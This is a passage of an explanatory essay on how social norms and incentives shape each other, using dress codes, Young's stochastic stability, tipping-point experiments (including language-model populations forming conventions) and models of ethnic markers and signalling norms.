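# How Norms and Incentives Shape Each Other: Models of Players Who Change the Rules of Their Game

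## Norms, incentives and the rules of a game

Social norms are shared, mostly unwritten rules of behavior that a group enforces with disapproval or punishment. They govern such things as what to wear to a funeral, how close to stand to a stranger and who inherits the farm. Philosophers, economists, anthropologists and political scientists study them, often with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), most social scientists treat norms as given and concentrate on when people will obey them. Some researchers have tried to model both how a norm changes people's incentives and how the resulting behavior changes the norm. Dress codes are a useful example because nearly everybody has lived under one and most people have seen one change.

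### Two styles of dress

Take an office whose staff meet in pairs, and who choose each morning between formal and casual clothes. A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, the *strategies* open to each of them, and a *payoff* for every combination of choices, a number that stands for how well a player does. The strategies here are just the two styles. In a richer game a strategy can be a whole plan, such as "formal, except on Fridays". Suppose that two people who dress alike get on well and two who don't feel awkward:

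| | Other wears formal | Other wears casual |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Casual** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the person choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other person. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Everyone dressing formally is one equilibrium and everyone dressing casually is another, and the payoffs favour neither. Game theorists call this a *coordination game* because the players do best by matching each other.

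The philosopher David Lewis built his account of *convention* on such games in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, under which a pattern of behaviour is a convention when everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, all have roughly the same preferences, and each wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. Each would also want everyone to follow some alternative pattern if nearly everyone followed that one instead, which makes conventions arbitrary. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

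Scholars dispute whether dress fits the definition. The philosopher Wayne Davis objects that fashions solve no coordination problem, since people do not usually care how others dress. That seems true of a stranger's socks but not of what people wear to the office. In *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), the economist H. Peyton Young lists dress codes among the ways people signal membership of a group, and he argues that such a code persists because people think badly of those who depart from it. Someone who wears jeans among people in suits is judged unfavourably even if nobody present has any preference about the clothes themselves.

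Other dress problems don't involve matching. Suppose two rivals for a promotion can each dress plainly or expensively. If both dress plainly, each gets 2. If only one dresses up, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both dress up, neither has an advantage but both have paid for expensive clothes, so each gets 1. Whatever the rival does, dressing up gives a player one more unit, so both dress up and get 1 instead of 2. A *social dilemma* is a game in which all players gain if all cooperate, but each is tempted not to. This two-player form is the prisoner's dilemma. Here, a "cooperative game" means a game whose players can gain by cooperating. Mathematicians also use the phrase for the formal theory of coalitions, which is a separate subject.

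A *norm* is a convention that people hold each other to. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people comply when they believe both that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). If people in an office wear suits only to avoid awkwardness, wearing suits is a convention, but it becomes a norm if they also think less of a colleague in a T-shirt. *Norm content* is the behavior a norm requires or forbids, as distinct from how severely people punish lapses. Two offices may punish lapses equally severely even though one requires suits and the other forbids them.

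Bicchieri's formal model keeps the two apart. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write the content as a function that takes what a player expects the others to do and returns what that player ought to do. The player's utility is then

$$U = \pi - k \times L,$$

where $\pi$ is the material payoff, $L$ is the largest loss that a breach of the norm inflicts on anyone who kept to it, and $k$ is how much the player cares. Put the promotion rivals under a norm whose content is "dress plainly if the other does". Breaking it costs the plain rival 2 units (a fall from 2 to 0), so the one who dresses up gets $3 - 2k$ instead of 3. Keeping to it pays 2. Compliance is therefore the better choice whenever $k$ exceeds one half. If the rival dresses up, the norm asks for nothing and dressing up is still the better reply. The game now has two equilibria, both plain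 or both expensive, and Bicchieri's general claim is just this: a norm that people recognise turns a dilemma into a coordination game.

### How a style spreads

None of this tells us how an office gets to one equilibrium or the other. Evolutionary game theory supplies the motion. Biologists developed it for animals whose success depends on what the rest of the population is doing, but "evolution" can equally mean change in beliefs and habits. Its central rule, the *replicator equation*, is that a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it from a version in separate steps:

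$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{payoff of the style}}{\text{average payoff}}.$$

Suppose 60 per cent of the office wears formal dress, and everyone has a base payoff of 1, plus 1 for meeting someone dressed the same way. A formal dresser meets another with probability 0.6 and so earns 1.6 on average, while a casual dresser earns 1.4. The office average is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.52, and the new share of formal dressers is 0.6 × 1.6 / 1.52, or about 63 per cent. The share rises to 67 per cent at the next step, and eventually everyone dresses formally. If the office had started at 40 per cent formal, everyone would eventually have dressed casually.

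The equation does not need anyone to breed, or to reason about equilibria. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives it from copying. At each moment one randomly chosen person looks at another. If the other did better in their latest encounter, the first copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap; if not, nothing happens. In a very large population the share $x$ of formal dressers then changes at the rate

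$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_F - \pi_C),$$

up to a choice of time unit, where $\pi_F$ and $\pi_C$ are the average payoffs of formal and casual dress. The factor $x(1-x)$ is there because people can change style only by looking at someone who dresses differently, and such meetings are rare when nearly everyone dresses alike. This is a decent first picture of how clothes spread, though a fragile one: Fontanari also shows that the equation fails if the probability of copying is not a straight-line function of the gap.

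### Two ways an incentive can move

An *incentive* is the difference in payoff between one available action and another, given what others do. In the office, the incentive to dress formally was 0.2 at the start (1.6 against 1.4). After one step it had grown to about 0.26 because more people were wearing suits, although the payoff table had not changed.

The incentives in a game can change while its rules stay the same. Topaz (2025), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, models a population of people who defend democratic institutions, people who disrupt them, and a public that spares the disruptors and penalises those who confront them. Disruption is advantageous when nearly everyone belongs to that public, but not when nearly everyone is a defender. The nine payoffs stay fixed and only the shares of the three groups change, though a journalist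 might well write that the rules of politics had changed.

The other kind of change is in the payoff table itself. Suppose the staff come to disapprove of casual dress, and that this costs a casual dresser 0.5 units in every meeting, whoever the other person is. Then suppose that they disapprove of formal dress instead, and just as strongly. With 60 per cent of the office in suits, and leaving out the base payoff, the results are these:

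| | Formal earns | Casual earns | Incentive to dress formally | Formal dress spreads if its share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 50% |
| Norm against casual dress | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 | 25% |
| Norm against formal dress | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 75% |

People wear the same clothes in each of these cases, but their incentives differ. The two norms are equally strong and differ only in content, which is enough to reverse the direction in which office dress drifts. A modeller can often redescribe a changing game as a larger fixed one, but it still matters whether an incentive changed because people behaved differently or because the content of a norm changed.

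### What it means to rewrite a rule

Who changes the payoff table depends on what one takes a rule to be, and Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, distinguish two schools. The economist Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". On that view, rules are constraints set before play begins, and they fix what players may do and what follows if they do it. Enforcement is treated separately, mainly as a cost.

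On this view, people change a game's rules by acting at a higher level, where those rules are chosen. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a hierarchy of everyday rules, rules for choosing them, and constitutional rules above both. For example, a school that wants to drop its uniform needs a vote of its governors, and the school's charter determines who the governors are. A rule changes when a coalition that is large enough under the higher rules agrees to change it. The outcome may not be good for the school as a whole, because those who hold the votes may prefer what suits them.

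But people ignore many rules. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) describes how, in 2010, ten French ministers proposed repealing a 1799 law against women wearing trousers, which no one had tried to enforce for a long time. Greif and Kingston give the example of highways in Massachusetts, where the speed limit is 65 miles an hour but police stop cars at 85 and never at 68. One can say that drivers and police follow an "informal rule" of about 75, but then that informal rule needs explaining.

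The other school sees a rule as an equilibrium. Americans drive on the right because they expect others to, and the traffic law matters chiefly because newcomers learn from it what to expect. A law that put men on the right and women on the left would fail, since no driver would want to follow it. Changing a rule then means changing many people's expectations at once. A legislature that announces a new rule succeeds only if people will want to follow it once they expect others to. One person can't change the rule alone, because whoever abandons the old pattern first is worse off. For example, staff who would all be happier in casual clothes may go on wearing suits for years.

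Hindriks and Guala combine the two views by defining an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium. The players have a coordination problem with several solutions, choose one by making their actions depend on a shared signal, and can put that solution into words. The last requirement excludes animals. Males of the woodland butterfly *Pararge aegeria* compete for patches of sunlight, and the first to arrive nearly always keeps the patch. This is an equilibrium, but the butterflies, unlike people, cannot invent and try a different rule.

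Both schools replied. Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, holds that the equilibrium account is the fundamental one and that Nash equilibrium is the right kind for it. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, answers that a definition serves to classify things and should not depend on how people turn out to behave, and so he returns to the rules account. The joint view is more useful than either for studying how norms change, because it separates the wording of a rule from the pattern of behaviour. When the two differ, as when a firm's handbook requires business attire but the whole staff wears jeans, each can influence the other.

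### The feedback loop and three tests

Young calls a positive feedback loop between social and individual behaviour the key to norm dynamics. The more people follow a norm, the more each of them gains by following it, which is why norms stay stable for a long time and then change quickly. This loop links behaviour and incentives, and it can operate within a fixed payoff table, as it does in the office. When players can change the rules, the loop is longer, because the content of norms affects payoffs, payoffs affect behaviour, and behaviour affects the content of norms. A model of this longer loop has to pass three tests.

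1. Can norm content change, and can new content appear?
2. Do payoffs change because content changes?
3. Does the resulting behaviour change content again?

The replicator equation alone cannot produce new strategies, because it multiplies each strategy's present share and a share of zero stays at zero. In this model, an office that starts with only suits and jeans will never adopt a uniform. In Topaz's simulations of finite populations, even existing strategies disappear when the last person using one switches to another, and disruption keeps returning only if he reintroduces lost strategies by hand. Any model in which new norms arise needs another source of them, such as error, experiment or invention.

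The test about payoffs excludes cases where something other than a norm changes the payoff table. For example, a heatwave makes suits uncomfortable, and a fall in the price of wool makes them cheaper. Either could change how many people in an office wear suits.

Many otherwise good models leave out the effect of people's actions on norms. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed in 2000 that people sort themselves and others into social categories, each with prescriptions for how members should look and act, and that they suffer when conduct departs from those prescriptions. The content of the prescriptions therefore affects payoffs, but each person takes the prescriptions as given. Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out that Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge only informally that people's actions might alter the prescriptions.

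Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin come closer with their concept of quasi-parameters, conditions that an institution gradually changes through its own operation until they reach a threshold where people no longer have reason to keep to it. For example, pupils might resent a school uniform slightly more each year until no teacher will enforce it. This is enough to explain how a rule collapses, but to pass the third test a model must also explain how the pupils' conduct affects what the next rule requires them to wear.

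## How one convention wins out while the payoffs stay fixed

Many firms that expected suits for decades now expect jeans. A model in which office members copy each other can't explain this change, because the office settles on whichever style had the head start and stays there for good. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) shows how people's mistakes can move a group out of a settled convention.

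Each of his players sees a sample of what others did recently, assumes that people will keep acting the same way, and picks the action that would then give the highest payoff. The players don't plan ahead, and they lack the common knowledge that Lewis's definition of convention requires. With a small probability ε, a player does something else, out of inattention, curiosity or an odd belief about the others.

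### Counting the mistakes

Suppose two people who both wear style A now get 3 each, two who both wear style B get 2 each, and two who mismatch get nothing. If a share $p$ of the office wears A, the average payoff is $3p$ from wearing A and $2(1-p)$ from wearing B. These are equal at $p = 0.4$, so a player prefers A once more than 40 per cent of the office wears it. Dislodging B therefore takes a switch by more than 40 per cent of the office, while dislodging A takes more than 60 per cent.

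That difference matters a great deal when deviations are rare. Take an office of twelve, where everyone responds to what all twelve wore the day before and each person independently wears the wrong style one morning in ten. The office leaves B only if at least five people wear the wrong style on the same morning, which happens about once in 230 mornings, or roughly once in a working year. It leaves A only if at least eight do, which happens about once in 290,000 mornings, or more than a thousand working years. Over the long run the office spends about 99.9 per cent of its time in A, whatever people wore on the first day.

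If people slip only one morning in twenty, both kinds of change become rarer, but the office spends even less of its time in B: one day in 11,400 instead of one in 1,270. Let $\mu_\varepsilon(x)$ be the share of time that the population spends in state $x$ over the long run. Convention $x$ is *stochastically stable* if

$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \mu_\varepsilon(x) > 0.$$

As mistakes become vanishingly rare, A is the only state where the population still spends more than a negligible share of its time. The long-run share does not depend on the starting point, because enough mistakes can move the population from any state to any other.

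A stochastically stable convention need not be the one people would choose. Suppose a player who wears A among people in B now loses 2 units because they sneer, while everything else stays the same. A player then prefers A only when more than 57 per cent wear it, and B becomes the stable convention even though everyone would be better off in A. Game theorists call B *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better bet against a partner equally likely to wear either style. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a teaching text, adds that if a norm benefits everybody, including those who ignore it, the size of that benefit doesn't affect whether the norm spreads, since it gives nobody a reason to switch.

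The other difficulty is how long it can take to leave a convention. In an office of 120 people with the same error rate of one in ten, leaving B takes 49 simultaneous mistakes, and the chance of that on a given morning is less than one in a million billion. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, eases the problem by letting each person see only a random sample of the others. The number of mistakes needed to overturn a convention then depends on the size of the sample, not the population.

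### Norms that last and then collapse

Rare mistakes thus account for the long stable periods and sudden shifts that Young sees in norms. His model also implies that communities that rarely meet will settle on different conventions by chance, and that practices within each community will vary less than its circumstances warrant. His best evidence comes from Illinois farm leases under which landlord and tenant split the harvest. Of several thousand farms that he studied with Mary Burke, over 98 per cent of those on share contracts used one of three splits: half and half, two-fifths to three-fifths, or one-third to two-thirds. In Tazewell County in the north, the split was almost always half and half, although the best farms there were nearly twice as productive as the worst. In Effingham County in the south, tenants most often got two-thirds. Some unmeasured regional difference might explain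 part of this, but it would be unlikely to produce such neat fractions.

Young also recounts the end of foot binding in China. For centuries parents bound their daughters' feet because the parents of sons expected it, and imperial edicts failed to stop the practice. Then reformers organised societies in which families pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had almost disappeared within a generation. That speed fits the theory, but the theory explains such shifts by accidental deviations that happen to coincide, whereas these families agreed to deviate together because they wanted the custom gone.

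### Deviating on purpose

*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) builds that motive into the model. It covers conventions that favour one group over another, such as segregated seating on buses in the American South. In an example with 100 landlords and 300 tenants, an unequal contract gives a tenant 1 and a landlord 4, an equal contract gives both 3, and failing to agree on a contract gives both nothing. The equal contract is fairer and produces more in total.

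If mistakes are random, the easiest way out of the unequal contract is for 25 landlords to offer the equal one by accident. Tenants, who have little to lose, then find it worth holding out for equality. So in the standard model the privileged group brings down its own privileges by blundering. Hwang and colleagues think this has history backwards. In their version, people mostly deviate towards the contract that their own side prefers. The extreme case, in which nobody ever deviates against the interest of their group, reverses the result:

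| | Random mistakes | Deliberate deviation only |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the unequal contract takes | 25 landlords | 172 tenants |
| Leaving the equal contract takes | 75 landlords | 75 landlords |
| Stochastically stable contract | Equal | Unequal |

Being a large group hurts the tenants here. The landlords give in only when more than four-sevenths of the tenants defy them, and if each tenant decides independently, a large group is far less likely than a small one to reach that share by chance. With only 100 tenants, 58 defiant ones would be enough and the equal contract would last, but with more than about 131 tenants it would not. This effect is separate from the familiar problem that members of a large group leave the effort to each other.

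In his 1996 paper, Young proved that random mistakes favour conventions that are efficient and that treat the worst-off group about as well as any available convention could. Hwang and colleagues show that when people deviate deliberately instead, an unequal and inefficient convention can outlast a better one, even if no elite passes laws to protect it.

The model's parameter ι measures how deliberate deviations are. People deviate towards their preferred contract with probability ε and towards the other with probability $\varepsilon^\iota$, so ι = 1 means random mistakes. In the example, the unequal contract wins once ι exceeds 3. Hwang and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Lim and Neary in which subjects departed from their best reply 20.85 per cent of the time when that reply was the option they liked less, and only 2.25 per cent of the time when it was the one they liked more.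 Taken at face value, those rates give an ι of about 2.4. People clearly do deviate on purpose, but not quite enough to keep the tenants in the unequal contract in this example. It would be enough if the inequality were milder.

I would put more weight on another assumption, that deviators act independently. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real acts of defiance are probably correlated. Young had already shown that when people deviate in blocs, the number of separate events needed to overturn a convention falls in proportion to the size of the bloc. If tenants defy their landlords in blocs of 20, nine blocs are enough, compared with 75 landlords acting singly. A tenants' union, or a natural-foot society, could therefore undo the disadvantage of being the larger group.

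### How large a minority it takes

Committed groups of this kind have also been studied in experiments. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, the computer paired people at random and showed them the same picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. A match earned 10 cents and a mismatch cost 10 cents. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know the size of their group. Every group soon settled on a single name.

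The experimenters then had confederates in each group start typing a different name, and keep typing it whatever happened. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

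Both names paid the same, so a player should switch only after meeting the new name more than half the time. A quarter of the group using the new name is enough to change the convention because people have short memories. Centola and colleagues found that a rule in Young's style, "use the name you met most often in your last twelve or so meetings", predicted about 80 per cent of choices. If a quarter of the group are confederates, about one person in 70 will by chance have met the new name in most of their last twelve meetings, compared with about one in 1,500 if 15 per cent are. Each convert makes others more likely to switch, so above the threshold the new name keeps spreading.

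Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. The experiment used only ten groups, and people have no strong feelings about the name of a stranger in a photograph. In their simulations, described in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the threshold rises to 40 per cent when people remember their last hundred meetings, and falls below 10 per cent when the new convention pays twice as much as the old.

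### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with large language models as the players. Each population was 24 copies of one model, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four. The copies played in pairs. Each picked a letter from a list of ten, winning 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt gave each copy a record of its last five rounds and did not mention a wider population. Populations of all four models settled on a shared letter, and those of three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds.

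The letters had equal payoffs, yet some won far more often than others. Individual preference explains only part of this. In a test with just Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memory chose the two almost equally, but by their third round they chose M 56 per cent of the time, because they responded unevenly to failure. A copy that had played M and then Q, and mismatched both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. A copy that had played Q and then M, with the same result, went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small biases like these add up across a population until one letter is much harder to displace, as style A was in the office, though here the payoffs were equal.

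The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was the established convention. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised a coordination game from their training data and reproduced the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked took the game to have only two players. The obvious strategy in a two-player game is to stick with the first letter that works. A population that did so rigidly would never agree, because different pairs start with different letters. A model that was only reproducing agreement would also not give it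 up under pressure from a minority. This is a good answer about how the models reach agreement, but a weaker one about which letter wins, since the lopsided responses must come from training.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a follow-up experiment with eleven pairs of words, in which the collective preference grew stronger as the population grew. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That outcome could not have been otherwise, so it lacks the arbitrariness that Lewis required of a convention. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play together, the stronger model's choice takes over. These populations are useful for checking the mechanics of tipping, but they are a poor guide to how large a minority would change a human dress code.

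### A fixed menu

These models pass half of the first of the three tests for the longer loop. The prevailing convention can change, and mistakes can revive a style that nobody wears any more, which cannot happen under the replicator equation. But players can only err towards styles that the modeller has already listed, even when the styles are themselves rules. In his 1996 paper, Young lets husbands and wives choose who owns the property in a marriage and calls this choosing the rules of the game, but he specifies the three possible arrangements and their payoffs in advance.

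The models fail the second test because the payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 never change. They also fail the third, because behaviour selects a convention from the list but never changes the options on it.

The history of duelling, another of Young's cases, does not fit on such a list. When pistols made duels deadlier, the French went back to rapiers and adopted rules of engagement that limited serious injury, while the English and Americans kept pistols. French gentlemen still had to fight when challenged, but they had changed what the norm required, which made it less dangerous to obey.

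## How clothing becomes a sign of whom to trust

Communities that rarely meet can settle on different conventions by chance, as Young's model implies. A newcomer to one of them can see what the locals wear but not how they expect a deal to go or a guest to behave, and often learns this by getting it wrong. If clothes happened to vary with customs, people could use them to find partners whose expectations matched their own, and what people wore would start to affect who dealt with them.

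McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, worked out how clothing could become a sign of whom to trust without anybody intending it. Their model was meant for ethnic dress and dialect, but it fits any *group marker*, meaning a visible trait that goes with group membership.

### Two villages and two scarves

In the model, people deal with each other in pairs within their own village. Each follows one of two customs, such as expecting payment on delivery or expecting it after the harvest. Both people get 1 from a deal, plus a bonus δ if their customs match. Nobody knows a stranger's custom in advance. Everyone also wears a red or a blue scarf, which has no direct effect on payoffs. People tend to deal with others who wear the same color, and they copy those who do well, usually adopting their scarf and custom together.

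Suppose that in the northern village 60 of 100 people wear red scarves and 60 pay on delivery, but the two traits are unrelated. Then 36 people wear red and pay on delivery, 24 wear red and pay after the harvest, 24 wear blue and pay on delivery, and 16 wear blue and pay after the harvest. In the southern village the proportions are reversed. Nobody in either village can guess a person's custom from the scarf. If all 200 people mix, 52 of the 100 in red pay on delivery, and 52 of the 100 in blue pay after the harvest. The scarf is now a very slightly useful clue, because the villages differed in both scarf colour and payment custom. In McElreath and colleagues' example the villages start further apart, at 90 and 10 per cent, and after mixing 82 per cent of people have the scarf that goes with their custom.

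A trickle of migrants has the same effect on a smaller scale. Let $p$ be the share of a village that pays on delivery, $q$ the share that wears red, and $D$ the covariance between the two, which is zero when they are unrelated. Bars mark the same quantities in the neighbouring villages, and $m$ is the proportion of people whom migrants replace. Then migration changes the covariance by

$$\Delta D = m\,[\,\bar{D} - D + (p-\bar{p})(q-\bar{q})\,].$$

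The last product is positive whenever a village is ahead of its neighbours in both respects, or behind in both.

Copying then enlarges the clue. Take the mixed population of 200, with a bonus of 0.5, and let people deal with someone in their own scarf seven times in ten and with anyone at all the other three. McElreath and colleagues used the same two values as their standard case. If people copy each combination of scarf and custom in proportion to how well it pays, the arithmetic runs as follows:

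| Rounds of copying | People whose scarf goes with their custom | Gain per meeting from wearing that scarf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 74% | 0.17 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.32 |

People with the more common combinations meet others like themselves a little more often, earn a little more and attract a few more imitators, which makes those combinations more common still. Nobody prefers one scarf to another, and at the start the choice hardly matters. Thirty rounds later, wearing the wrong scarf lowers a person's earnings by nearly a third of a unit in every meeting.

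### What stops a marker from forming

This growth depends on people taking scarf and custom together. If somebody takes the scarf from one neighbour and the custom from another, that breaks the link between the two for that person. In the example, the slight initial correlation dies out if more than about 12 people in 100 do this in each round. It also fails to grow if people ignore scarves when choosing whom to deal with.

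The table also assumes that exactly half the population follows each custom. If 51 per cent pay on delivery, they match more often than the rest, and their lead grows by about a fifth in the first round, while the correlation between scarf and custom grows by only about a seventh. In a fully mixed population, one custom would therefore usually drive out the other before the scarves meant anything. Villages have to stay partly separate so that each can keep its own custom while migrants continue to renew the correlation. McElreath and colleagues found that this separation is needed to create markers but not always to keep them. Once scarves are accurate guides to custom and people follow them strictly, both customs can survive in a mixed population.

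The full equations are too complicated to solve, so the results come from simulations. When the two villages kept different customs, they usually came to dress differently too. In one run, the same marker was more common in both villages at the start, at 80 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other, and each village still ended up with its own marker. Adding more villages made a difference in dress more likely. Villages that shared the same customs never came to dress differently in any simulation.

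Dress also became a better guide near borders than deep inside a territory, where nearly everyone has the same custom. McElreath and colleagues cite data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya that seem to show this pattern, though they consider the data too limited to test it.

They chose a coordination game because they think the more familiar explanation, that people wear markers to direct kindness to their own group, doesn't work. Anyone could put on the scarf, accept help and give none, and such people would do better than the helpers and spread. With payment customs, nobody gains from cheating, since wearing the wrong scarf only attracts partners who expect something else. Markers can still go with cooperation. If a group punishes those who don't cooperate, the punishment keeps people cooperating and turns a social dilemma into a coordination game, as it did for Bicchieri's promotion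 rivals. The scarf can then show which rules a person is used to, which helps people who cooperate find each other.

### Triangles and circles

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested the idea in a laboratory. They split each population of ten players into two halves of five, and everyone played a coordination game with two actions, A and B. In one half, two players got 41 points each if both chose A and 21 each if both chose B. In the other half, these rewards were reversed. Two players who chose differently got 1 point each in either half. In each of 80 periods, one player from each half swapped places. Players knew about the swaps, but not who had moved or which half they themselves were in.

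Each player also chose a triangle or a circle every period, but the shape had no direct effect on points. Before choosing, a player saw the last action, shape and score of one other person in the same half, as Efferson and Lalive explain in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*. After the swap, players could ask for a partner with the same shape or accept anyone. In the control condition, the experimenters reassigned all the shapes at random after the swap, so a shape could never become a reliable clue.

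In the first five periods, shapes predicted behaviour no better among players who kept them than in the control. In the last five, they predicted it much better, and 87 per cent of the players who kept them asked for a partner with their own shape, compared with about half in the control throughout. These players also earned more, averaging 27.5 points a period against 20.8. The correlation between shape and behaviour grew because players tended either to keep both or to change both, especially after a round in which they had earned 41 points. McElreath and colleagues had assumed that people learn in roughly this way.

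Efferson and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether players simply like people who resemble them. Asking for a partner with the same shape had been free, but now a successful request cost 1 point. When shapes could become informative, 55 to 60 per cent of players still made the request in later periods. In one comparison group, A and B paid the same everywhere, so everyone soon settled on A and the shapes were useless. In another, players had to keep their first shape for all 80 periods, even when they moved. In both comparison groups, only 15 to 25 per cent asked for a partner with their own shape. A few people may have had a mild taste for their own kind, but most favoured their own shape only when it helped them.

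Favouritism here means only a choice of partner; participants could not hurt or insult people with the other shape. The experimenters also built in the lasting difference between the two halves. In McElreath and colleagues' model, the villages maintain that difference themselves by copying whoever does well.

That difference seems to be essential. In *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022) gave players a blue or yellow virtual hat and had them play a coordination game in single groups of 10 or 20. In half the sessions, players met someone with their own hat colour three-quarters of the time. Nearly every group settled on one action regardless of hat colour. In a few groups, the two colours favoured different actions for a while, until one action won. Ozaita and colleagues conclude that simple markers may do little to create separate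 norms. But their players kept the same hats throughout and could not migrate, so a hat couldn't show that someone came from a different community. Their result agrees with Efferson and colleagues' second experiment, and it limits where McElreath and colleagues' model applies without contradicting it.

### Telling friend from foe

In all these games, players gain by being honest about who they are. But when groups are in conflict, an outsider may want to pass as a member, and a scarf that anyone can buy does little to prevent this. This may explain why some groups use markers that are expensive or painful to get.

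In *Parochial cooperation and the emergence of signalling norms*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2021) use *signalling norm* to mean a rule that people follow to mark themselves as members of a group. Examples in Przepiorka's *Signaling Norms* include dress codes, religious badges and table manners. Przepiorka and Diekmann argue that such norms arise when groups compete for scarce resources and people need to know whom to trust. These norms help people practise *parochial cooperation*, or cooperation with members of their own group. On this account, a person who follows the norm makes a commitment to the group rather than showing off a hidden quality such as wealth or stamina.

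Following the norm can commit people to their group by damaging their relations with everyone else. *The origin and function of arbitrary signals* gives the example of men who grew their hair long in the 1960s. Their hair gained them entry to a circle of like-minded people, but many others thought them uncivilised. A man who is unwelcome elsewhere has more reason to stay on good terms with his own circle, so its members can rely on him more.

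In *Signals of belonging*, Macanovic, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2024) add signalling norms to a *trust game*. One player, the truster, decides whether to deal with another, the trustee, who then honours or abuses the trust. If there is no deal, each gets 20. If both belong to the same group, the trustee does best by honouring the trust, which gives each of them 40. If they belong to different groups, honouring it gives each 30, while abusing it gives the trustee 35 and the truster 5. So trustees honour the trust of their own group and abuse that of the other.

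A truster who can't tell the groups apart should trust strangers only if more than 43 per cent of them are likely to be friends. Minorities therefore trust nobody and majorities trust everybody. A trustee can also pay a cost $c$ to display a sign that only fellow members recognise. If everyone in the group looks for the sign, displaying it is worthwhile when

$$c \le \alpha\,(40-20),$$

where α is the chance of meeting a fellow member. If people meet at random, α is the group's share of the population, which gives these results:

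| Group's share of the population | Trusters without signs | Highest cost worth paying for a sign | Members who must already display it before trusters do better by relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Trust nobody | 2 | None |
| 30% | Trust nobody | 6 | None |
| 60% | Trust everybody | 12 | 50% |
| 80% | Trust everybody | 16 | 81% |

A large group could afford the more expensive sign but has trouble adopting it. Its members already trust strangers, so a truster who insisted on a sign that few people wore would turn away friends. In a minority, a truster loses nothing by dealing with the first person who displays a sign.

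Macanovic and colleagues then simulated 500 players who copied the more successful members of their own group and occasionally changed their behaviour at random. At the start, nobody displayed a sign or looked for one. When signs cost 1 and random changes occurred at the higher rate, almost all minority groups fully adopted the norm. Majorities seldom adopted signs that cost anything, but free signs spread in groups of many sizes. Free signs also left minorities worse off overall, because minority members could no longer cheat majority members once the majority dealt only with people who displayed its sign.

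Chance had a large influence. With the lower rate of random change and a cost of 3, a group making up 30 per cent of the population developed the norm in only 5 of 20 runs. When outsiders could also recognise the sign and refuse to deal with anyone who wore it, fewer minorities developed one.

Macanovic and colleagues' simulations can't really test the idea that a marker works by cutting its wearer off from outsiders, although that last result seems to count against it. Nobody in the simulations can change groups and all trustees are honest with their own side, so a marker only gives information and has no loyalty to strengthen. To test whether markers strengthen commitment, a model would need people who could leave their group or were tempted to cheat its other members.

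### Three peoples who need each other

Tucker, Ringen and colleagues (2021), in *Ethnic Markers without Ethnic Conflict*, studied markers in south-western Madagascar, where ethnic groups depend on one another. The Masikoro are by reputation farmers and herders, the Mikea forest foragers and the Vezo fishers. They trade, intermarry and attend each other's rituals. The researchers asked 355 adults in six villages to sort photographs of strangers, some by ethnic group and others by whom they would want to work with.

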